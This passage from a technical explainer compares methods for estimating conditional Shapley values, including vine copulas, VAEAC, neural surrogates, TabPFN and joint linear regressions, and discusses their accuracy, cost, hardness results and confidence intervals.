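where z_k contains the row's values for the missing features. The weight is above 1 if knowing x_S makes those values more likely. In the four-row example with x₁ = 1 known, rows with x₂ = 1 get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average of the outputs is 0.5 × 1.6 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 52, the correct conditional value.

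Their simulations used ten features from a Burr distribution, which is skewed and has frequent extreme values. With 10,000 training rows, the reweighting method's error was about a fifth of the best earlier method's when dependence was strong, and about half when it was weaker. With only 100 rows, vines had little advantage, and some earlier methods did better than the flexible vines when dependence was weak. The test also suited vines, because a vine can represent the Burr distribution exactly.

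The reweighting method took about ten times as long as the Gaussian copula, and drawing values took up to a hundred times as long. One reason is that each ordering of the chain makes the calculation easy for only some coalitions, so with ten features, reweighting requires roughly 128 different vines. Discrete features make many of the calculations more complicated, so Aas, Nagler and colleagues left the sex of the abalone out of their analysis.

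### Categories and numbers together

In 2020, Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas published a method that uses conditional inference trees to handle data with both numbers and categories. For each coalition, it repeatedly splits the training rows on the known features, using significance tests to decide which feature to split on and when to stop. It then draws the missing values from the training rows in the same leaf as x. These values may not match x well if the leaf is broad. The method also needs a separate tree for every coalition, or 1,022 trees for ten features and 16,382 for fourteen.

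*Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2022) trains one model for all coalitions. A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a row of data into a distribution over short codes, and the decoder turns a code back into a distribution over rows. The paper's version, VAEAC, has two encoders. During training, the program hides a random subset of features in each row. One encoder receives the whole row and the other only the visible part. The networks learn to reproduce the hidden values and to make the two encoders' distributions similar.

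To explain a prediction, the program gives x_S to the second encoder, draws a code, and uses the decoder to generate the missing features. It can repeat this for any coalition without further training. Olsen and colleagues found that hiding some subsets more often than others during training greatly improved accuracy when there were many features. VAEAC also accepts training rows with missing entries.

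VAEAC doesn't assume a particular family of distributions for the data as a whole, but it relies on its networks to learn the dependence between features well. A poorly trained network can give wrong values for many coalitions at once, and its samples may still look plausible.

### Later comparisons

The widest comparison among these sources is *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). With eight Gaussian features and 1,000 training rows, methods that assumed the right distribution were generally the most accurate. With Burr features, the Gaussian method did worse, and VAEAC was usually second only to a method that assumed a Burr distribution. When the features were independent, the independence method was among the best and the simplest. It also did relatively better with only 100 rows, because the other methods need data to learn the dependence between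 features.

For real data, the study scored each estimator by the mean squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S), as Frye and colleagues had proposed. By the squared-error formula that justified using the mean, this score equals the score of the exact conditional values plus the mean squared distance between the estimates and those values. The first part is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means a more accurate estimator. In the four-row example with feature 1 known, the first part is 160. Marginal values score 250, so their mean squared distance from the conditional values is 90. On real data the first part is unknown, so we can rank estimators but can't tell how accurate the best one is.

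These are the scores for the simulation methods. The number of features is in brackets, and only scores in the same column are comparable:

| Method | Abalone (7) | Diabetes (10) | Red wine (11) | Census income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| weighted rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
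| conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |

Accounting for dependence matters most for abalone, where the features have an average correlation of 0.89. The Gaussian methods did well on the diabetes data, which look roughly Gaussian, but less well on the skewed wine data. Among the methods that simulate features, VAEAC was first or within 6% of first on every dataset. The best methods that learn v(S) directly scored better still on all four.

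VAEAC was consistent but slow. It took over two and a half hours of processor time on the abalone data, compared with less than four minutes for the Gaussian method, and five and a half days on the census data. Conditional inference trees were too slow to run on the census data.

Running the model being explained can also take up most of the computing time. Explaining 250 predictions with eight features and 250 draws per coalition requires 250 × 250 × 254 = 15,875,000 runs of the model. These runs took about 3 seconds for a linear model and 35 minutes for a more complex additive one. The simulated features do not depend on the model, so a user can reuse them to explain other models trained on the same data.

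The 2025 version of shapr that Jullum and colleagues describe includes all the methods in the table. It does not include vine copulas, which Aas, Nagler and colleagues had planned to add. Users can choose a different method for each coalition size, as in the combined method from 2019. Jullum and colleagues recommend comparing several methods on the data being analysed, and the package reports the score automatically. In their bicycle rental example, conditional inference trees scored clearly better than the independence method.

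This recommendation is sensible because no method was best on every dataset. A good score doesn't guarantee good explanations, since it averages over many inputs and coalitions. It also measures errors in coalition values, and these errors can partly cancel in the Shapley formula. But in the 2023 simulations, methods with better scores tended to have more accurate Shapley values.

### The cost of exact computation

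If we take the training data as the true distribution, there is no estimation error, and exact matching gives every conditional value. Computing one value takes only one pass through the data, but combining exponentially many of them into Shapley values is hard.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, map out when this is possible in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems. For linear regression, single decision trees, and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, the results are:

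| Distribution of the features | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| independent | polynomial | polynomial |
| training data | polynomial | NP-hard |
| hidden Markov model | polynomial | #P-hard |

A hidden Markov model generates the features one after another from a hidden state, which allows for many kinds of dependence. The gap between the marginal and conditional columns is easiest to understand for linear regression. A feature's marginal credit is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, so it can be computed without going through the coalitions. Its conditional credit depends on which rows match each coalition, and adding the feature can change the set of matching rows differently for each coalition.

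The two definitions agree when features are independent. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) starts from the conditional definition but also assumes independent features, as did much earlier work on the amount of computation required. The fast algorithms from this research therefore do not solve the problem of dependent features.

Some models are hard to explain even when the features are independent. Marzouk and colleagues prove this for several kinds of neural network and for forests that classify by majority vote. A forest that averages its trees' outputs is easier because its credits are the averages of the trees' credits, which doesn't hold for a majority vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that computing SHAP values takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, but the degree of the polynomial grows with that number, and a hardness result suggests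 that this is unavoidable.

These results describe the worst case as problems grow. With ten features and a few thousand rows, a computer can go through all 1,024 coalitions quickly, and the larger source of error is usually the estimated distribution. With fifty features there are about 10¹⁵ coalitions, so a program has to sample them even if the distribution is known exactly.

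## Can the subset value be learned directly, and how certain are the estimates?

The methods so far model the missing features first and then average the model's output over them. Regression estimates the average directly. Because v(S) is the guess from x_S with the smallest expected squared error, any regression that predicts f(X) from the features in S by minimising squared error is an estimate of v(S). It takes three steps:

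1. Run the model on every row of a table of past inputs and record the outputs.
2. For a coalition S, fit a regression that predicts these outputs from the features in S alone.
3. Put the explained input's values x_S into the regression.

The regression learns from the model's own outputs, so the rows don't need recorded outcomes.

In the four-row example, a regression of the output on x₁ gives 14 + 38x₁, which equals the correct value of 52 at x₁ = 1. A straight line is enough because x₁ has only two values. With continuous features, the form of the regression matters. In the earlier example with x₂ = x₁² and f = x₁ + x₂, a straight line in x₁ gives 1 + x₁, which is 3 at x₁ = 2, but the correct value is 6. Adding a squared term to the regression gives the correct value.

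Like the conditional inference trees, this method needs a separate fit for every coalition.

### One surrogate for every coalition

Frye and colleagues avoid these separate fits by training a single neural network, called a surrogate, that accepts any coalition. At each training step, the program takes a row, picks a random coalition S, hides the other features, and adjusts the network g so that its output moves closer to f(x) for the complete row. The loss is

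L(g) = E[(f(X) − g(X_S, S))²]

where the average is over random inputs and, independently, over random coalitions.

To see why this gives v(S), write m_S for E[f(X) | X_S], as before. For each coalition,

E[(f(X) − g(X_S, S))²] = E[(f(X) − m_S)²] + E[(m_S − g(X_S, S))²]

The first term on the right does not depend on g. The second is zero only if g equals the conditional value for almost every input. A sufficiently flexible network can match the conditional value for all coalitions at once, however often each one appears in training. A real network has limited capacity, so it will be most accurate for the coalitions that appear most often in training. Frye and colleagues draw coalitions according to the Shapley weights.

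The network also has to distinguish a hidden feature from a real value. If we hide features in the four-row example by setting them to 0, the input (1,0) could mean that x₂ is hidden and the subset value is 52, or that x₂ is really 0 and the subset value is 20. Frye and colleagues use −1 for hidden features, which never occurs in their data. Olsen and Christensen describe surrogates that use 0 and add an input for each feature to record whether it is hidden.

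Frye and colleagues compared their surrogate with a variational autoencoder that simulates the missing features. These are the mean squared differences between f(x) and the estimated v(S) on test data:

| Estimator | Drug use | Abalone | Census | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal value | 0.0634 | 0.0647 | 0.0344 | 0.0448 |
| simulation | 0.0536 | 0.0293 | 0.0300 | 0.0257 |
| surrogate | 0.0441 | 0.0200 | 0.0250 | 0.0121 |
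| exact matching | 0.0436 | – | – | – |

If we treat exact matching as correct for the drug data, subtracting 0.0436 from each estimator's score leaves its own error. The typical error is about 2 percentage points for the surrogate, 10 for simulation and 14 for the marginal value. The surrogate's scores also varied less when Frye and colleagues repeated the training.

### Moving the work to training

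Regression needs far fewer runs of the model than simulation. In the eight-feature test described earlier, simulation took 15,875,000 runs to explain 250 predictions. Regression would take 1,250, one for each of the 1,000 training rows and 250 explained inputs. In the experiments by Frye and colleagues, the surrogate needed about a tenth as many runs as simulation to reach the same random error.

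However, the regressions have to be trained. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* describes regression as often slow to train but quick to produce explanations, and simulation as the reverse. For an image classifier, Yeh and colleagues spent about 50 minutes training a surrogate and about 30 minutes computing the Shapley values of each image, so training took less time than explaining two images. But each model needs its own surrogate, while simulated features can be reused for any model of the same data.

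### Does a surrogate only memorise its data?

Yeh and colleagues object that a surrogate trained on a finite table converges to exact matching. They argue that, for a given coalition and combination of known values, the network's output affects only the errors on rows with exactly those values. The squared error over those rows is smallest when the network outputs the explained model's mean output on them. A network with no restrictions would therefore learn the same averages as exact matching, and would give features equal credit when no two rows share a value.

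The proof is correct, but it also applies to any other regression. For example, an unrestricted model of house prices would reproduce the price of every house in its training data. Regressions generalise because something restricts them, such as a smooth formula, a penalty on large coefficients or early stopping. If the explained input matches no training row, the training loss doesn't determine the network's output for that input, so the estimate depends entirely on these restrictions. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly regularised surrogate may not converge to exact matching.

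How much a surrogate memorises therefore has to be measured. In the census experiment by Yeh and colleagues, the surrogate's mean squared error was 0.0136 on training data and 0.0278 on validation data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the rows. The drug data can't resolve the question, because exact matching works well there too. The abalone result is better evidence against the objection. Most of the abalone measurements are continuous, so exact matches are rare, yet the surrogate had the lowest error on new animals.

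Yeh and colleagues also give an example where a surrogate fails. The model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with three independent standard normal features, and the explained input is (3, −3, 10). Feature 3 is irrelevant, so v({3}) should be 0. But no other row has x₃ near 10, so a method that relies on nearby rows uses only the explained input and estimates v({3}) as about 60. Even with 100,000 rows, their surrogate, a nearest-neighbour regression, gave feature 3 more credit than the average of the other two features.

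This failure comes from the type of regression. If we fit a straight line to 1,000 rows, including the explained one, the expected estimate of v({3}) is about 5. With 100,000 rows, it is close to 0. A straight line happens to be the right form here, but a value ten standard deviations from the mean would be hard for any flexible method to handle.

Their remaining point is that a surrogate doesn't account for how the model behaves between the rows of the table. This is a disadvantage. Simulation can run the model on new combinations of features, so it can become as accurate as we like if the distribution is known, while regression has to interpolate. More rows reduce the problem, and they are often easy to get because they don't need outcomes.

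### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one without further training. TabPFN, which learned from more than 100 million synthetic datasets, takes example rows with their answers and predicts the answers for other rows in a single pass. Olsen and Christensen (2026) use it to estimate conditional values in four ways:

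- Separate: for each coalition, TabPFN receives only the columns in S, with the model's outputs as the answers.
- Direct surrogate: it receives complete example rows, and only the explained input has missing features.
- Augmented surrogate: the example rows also have missing features, with some rows for every coalition.
- Augmented by size: as above, but with a separate set of examples for each coalition size.

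The augmented version uses at most 50,000 example rows, which is about 400 per coalition when the model has seven features but only three when it has fourteen.

Olsen and Christensen first tested these methods on simulated data with eight Gaussian features and a model with curved effects and interactions. Methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution were the most accurate, as expected. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and it beat the more flexible simulation methods when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. The direct surrogate did poorly, and they suggest this is because TabPFN's training data contained few tables with whole columns missing.

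On real data, they used the same models and test cases as the 2023 comparison, which makes the scores comparable. The table shows some of the results, with the best version of separate TabPFN for each dataset:

| Method | Abalone (7) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC simulation | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
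| linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN, separate | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the best score on the abalone and diabetes data, where the explained models are smooth. On the wine data, where the explained model is a random forest, random forests estimated the conditional values best. On the census data, where the explained model is CatBoost, CatBoost was the best estimator. These results fit the advice in both studies to choose a regression similar to the model being explained. A model with jumps tends to have conditional values with jumps, which smooth regressions blur.

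Where TabPFN is not the best method, Olsen and Christensen describe it as only slightly worse. That is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where its best score was 0.129 against 0.071 for random forests. Its other versions scored between 0.130 and 0.145, and the independence method also scored 0.145. Since the exact conditional values would score no more than about 0.071, TabPFN's mean squared distance from them is at least about 0.058, which corresponds to a typical error of at least about 0.24 points on the wine-quality scale.

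TabPFN's main advantage is speed. On an abalone dataset with eight features, it took 4 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for VAEAC, which had the best earlier score. On the census data, a single-pass version took 11 hours, compared with 35 days for CatBoost. These times are not directly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the older methods ran on ordinary processors. TabPFN also isn't always worth the extra time over a simpler method. On the diabetes data, where the explained model is linear, linear regressions scored 0.126 in under two seconds, while TabPFN took over 12 minutes to reach 0.125.

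### Fitting all linear regressions at once

Aanes (2026), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, speeds up the simplest kind of regression. If X is the table of features and f the list of model outputs, the coefficients for a coalition S are

b_S = (X_Sᵀ X_S)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ f

where X_S contains the columns in S and a column of ones for the intercept. The entries of X_SᵀX_S and X_Sᵀf are all in XᵀX and Xᵀf, so a program can compute these two once and reuse them for every coalition. Aanes combines the equations for all coalitions into one very large matrix that is almost entirely zeros, and solves them together with software designed for such matrices.

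An exact version leaves out the coefficients of the missing features. Two approximate versions keep them in the equations and force them to be nearly zero. Aanes recommends the exact version because it is about as fast and has no settings to tune. The table compares it with the package shapr, which can fit every regression or sample coalitions until the credits seem stable:

| Data | Features | Exact joint method | shapr, all coalitions | shapr, sampled coalitions |
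|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 11 | 3.7 seconds | 19 minutes | 17 minutes (used all 2,048) |
| Life expectancy | 16 | 1.1 minutes | 131 minutes | 16 minutes (2,744 of 65,536) |
| Simulated | 21 | 2.2 minutes | not run | 6.5 seconds (200 of 2,097,152) |

The joint method gave practically the same credits as shapr's full set of linear regressions, but this agreement doesn't show that either is close to the exact conditional values. All three explained models were linear, which is the easiest case. Linear regressions can be a poor choice for other models. In Olsen and Christensen's comparison, they scored slightly worse than the independence method on the wine and census data. The joint method also needs a lot of memory, and Aanes's computer ran out with more than about 21 features.

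### How errors reach the Shapley values

Estimated credits can be wrong for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: the coalition values are wrong, the program evaluated only some coalitions, or the table of past inputs is a finite sample.

An error in a coalition value reaches the credits through the Shapley weights. If the estimate of v(S) is too high by e, the credits change as follows:

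- Each feature in S gains e × (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!
- Each feature outside S loses e × |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

In the four-row example, using the marginal value of 40 instead of 52 for the coalition containing only feature 1 makes e = −12, which moves 6 from feature 1's credit to feature 2's. With ten features, an error in the value of a single-feature coalition is weighted by 1/10 in that feature's credit, while an error in the value of one five-feature coalition is weighted by only 1/1,260. Accuracy therefore matters most for very small and very large coalitions.

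The error in a feature's credit depends on how the errors in the estimates are related. Suppose there are ten features, the values for the empty and full coalitions are exact, and every other estimate has a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent, each credit has a typical error of 0.16. If these estimates are all exactly 1 too high, the errors cancel. But if they are 1 too high whenever a certain feature is known and 1 too low whenever it is missing, that feature's credit is 1.8 too high. An estimator could make errors like these if it models the relationship between that feature and the others incorrectly.

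*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) gives the general variance formula for a related problem, where the data themselves are uncertain. The variance of a credit is the sum, over coalitions S, of w(S)² times the variance of the addition v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), plus a covariance term for every pair of additions. In one of the paper's examples, a player adds the same random amount to every coalition, so averaging over coalitions doesn't reduce the variance.

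Sampling coalitions adds an error that more computing can remove. For the life expectancy data, the credits from 2,744 sampled coalitions typically differed from those based on all 65,536 by 0.038 years, or about two weeks. The package shapr estimates how much the credits vary with the sample by resampling the coalitions it has evaluated, and stops once that variation is small. The credits can be stable even when the coalition values are wrong, because resampling doesn't test how the program estimated those values.

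Even if we evaluate every coalition and assume nothing about the distribution, the credits still depend on which rows were sampled. Suppose we draw 100 rows from the four-row example and use exact matching to explain (1,1). The credits for features 1 and 2 vary around 12.5 and 14.5, with standard deviations of about 1.5 and 1.9. In about one sample in five, feature 1 wrongly gets more credit than feature 2. With 10,000 rows, the standard deviations would be a tenth as large, and this mistake would almost never happen.

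### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives such intervals for conditional values, but only for importance averaged over inputs. The paper's coalition function is minus the expected squared error of the conditional value. This differs from explained variance only by a constant, so the importances are the same as Owen and Prieur's, which are 220.5 and 300.5 in the four-row example.

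The method estimates v(S) by simulating the missing features, so the estimate has random error. With B draws, this error increases the expected squared distance from f(x) by the variance of the output given x_S, divided by B. With feature 1 known in the four-row example, 20 draws would give an expected squared distance of 168 instead of 160. To remove this bias, the method splits the draws into two halves, estimates v(S) from each, and multiplies the two differences from f(x) instead of squaring one.

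With 500 rows and five independent Gaussian features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulations. When the method assumed the wrong kind of dependence between two features, this coverage fell to 80% and 88% for those features. It was worst when two features had a correlation of 0.9, and more data made it worse still. These are the results for one of the two:

| Rows | Actual standard deviation of the estimates | Average standard error reported | Coverage |
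|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

The intervals become narrower as the table grows, but the estimates hardly become more precise. The paper calls the estimator consistent because its bias disappears, but consistency also requires the estimates to settle around the true value, which these simulations don't show. For features with correlations above about 0.9, the paper recommends treating them as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

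Whitehouse and colleagues also use marginal values to construct intervals for the mean absolute credit and the mean squared credit across inputs. Neither result measures how uncertain the explanation of a single prediction is, because a feature's average importance can be estimated precisely even when its credit for an unusual input is very uncertain.

Estimation is harder for a single input because only rows with similar known values provide direct evidence about it, and these are scarce for large coalitions. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a method by Miftachov and colleagues that gives intervals for a single input, but its error shrinks more slowly as the data grow, and it requires smoothness assumptions.

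*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) also produces intervals for single inputs. It gives credit to whole types of data instead of individual features, and uses Shapley values computed for other cases to set the width of its intervals. If those computed values share a bias, the intervals will have it too.

For a single prediction, a practical alternative is to repeat the whole estimation on resampled tables and see how much the credits change. This measures random error but can miss error caused by a wrong assumption. In the example with x₂ = x₁², a straight-line regression would give nearly the same wrong value in every large sample.

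### Checking estimates without the true values

The score in the tables above doesn't require the true conditional values, but it has to be computed on held-out inputs that were not used in the estimation. If no two training rows share a value, exact matching scores zero, the best possible score, on the training rows. The true conditional values would score worse, even though the explanations from exact matching are useless.

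The score also depends on how we weight the coalitions. Olsen and Christensen weight them all equally. With ten features, coalitions of four, five or six features then make up 66% of the score. Those with one or nine features make up only 2%, although an error on any one of them affects the credits most. Frye and colleagues use Shapley weights, which give every coalition size the same total weight. An estimator could do well on one version of the score and poorly on the other, so it's useful to see the scores for each coalition size.

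The individual differences f(x) − v̂(S), where v̂(S) is the estimate, give a more local check than their average square. If the estimate is correct, the differences average to zero among inputs with similar known values. In the example with x₂ = x₁², the differences for the straight-line estimate average to zero over all inputs, but to about 3 among inputs with x₁ near 2. Anyone can run this check around the input they want to explain if enough held-out rows have similar known values, but for large coalitions there are often too few.
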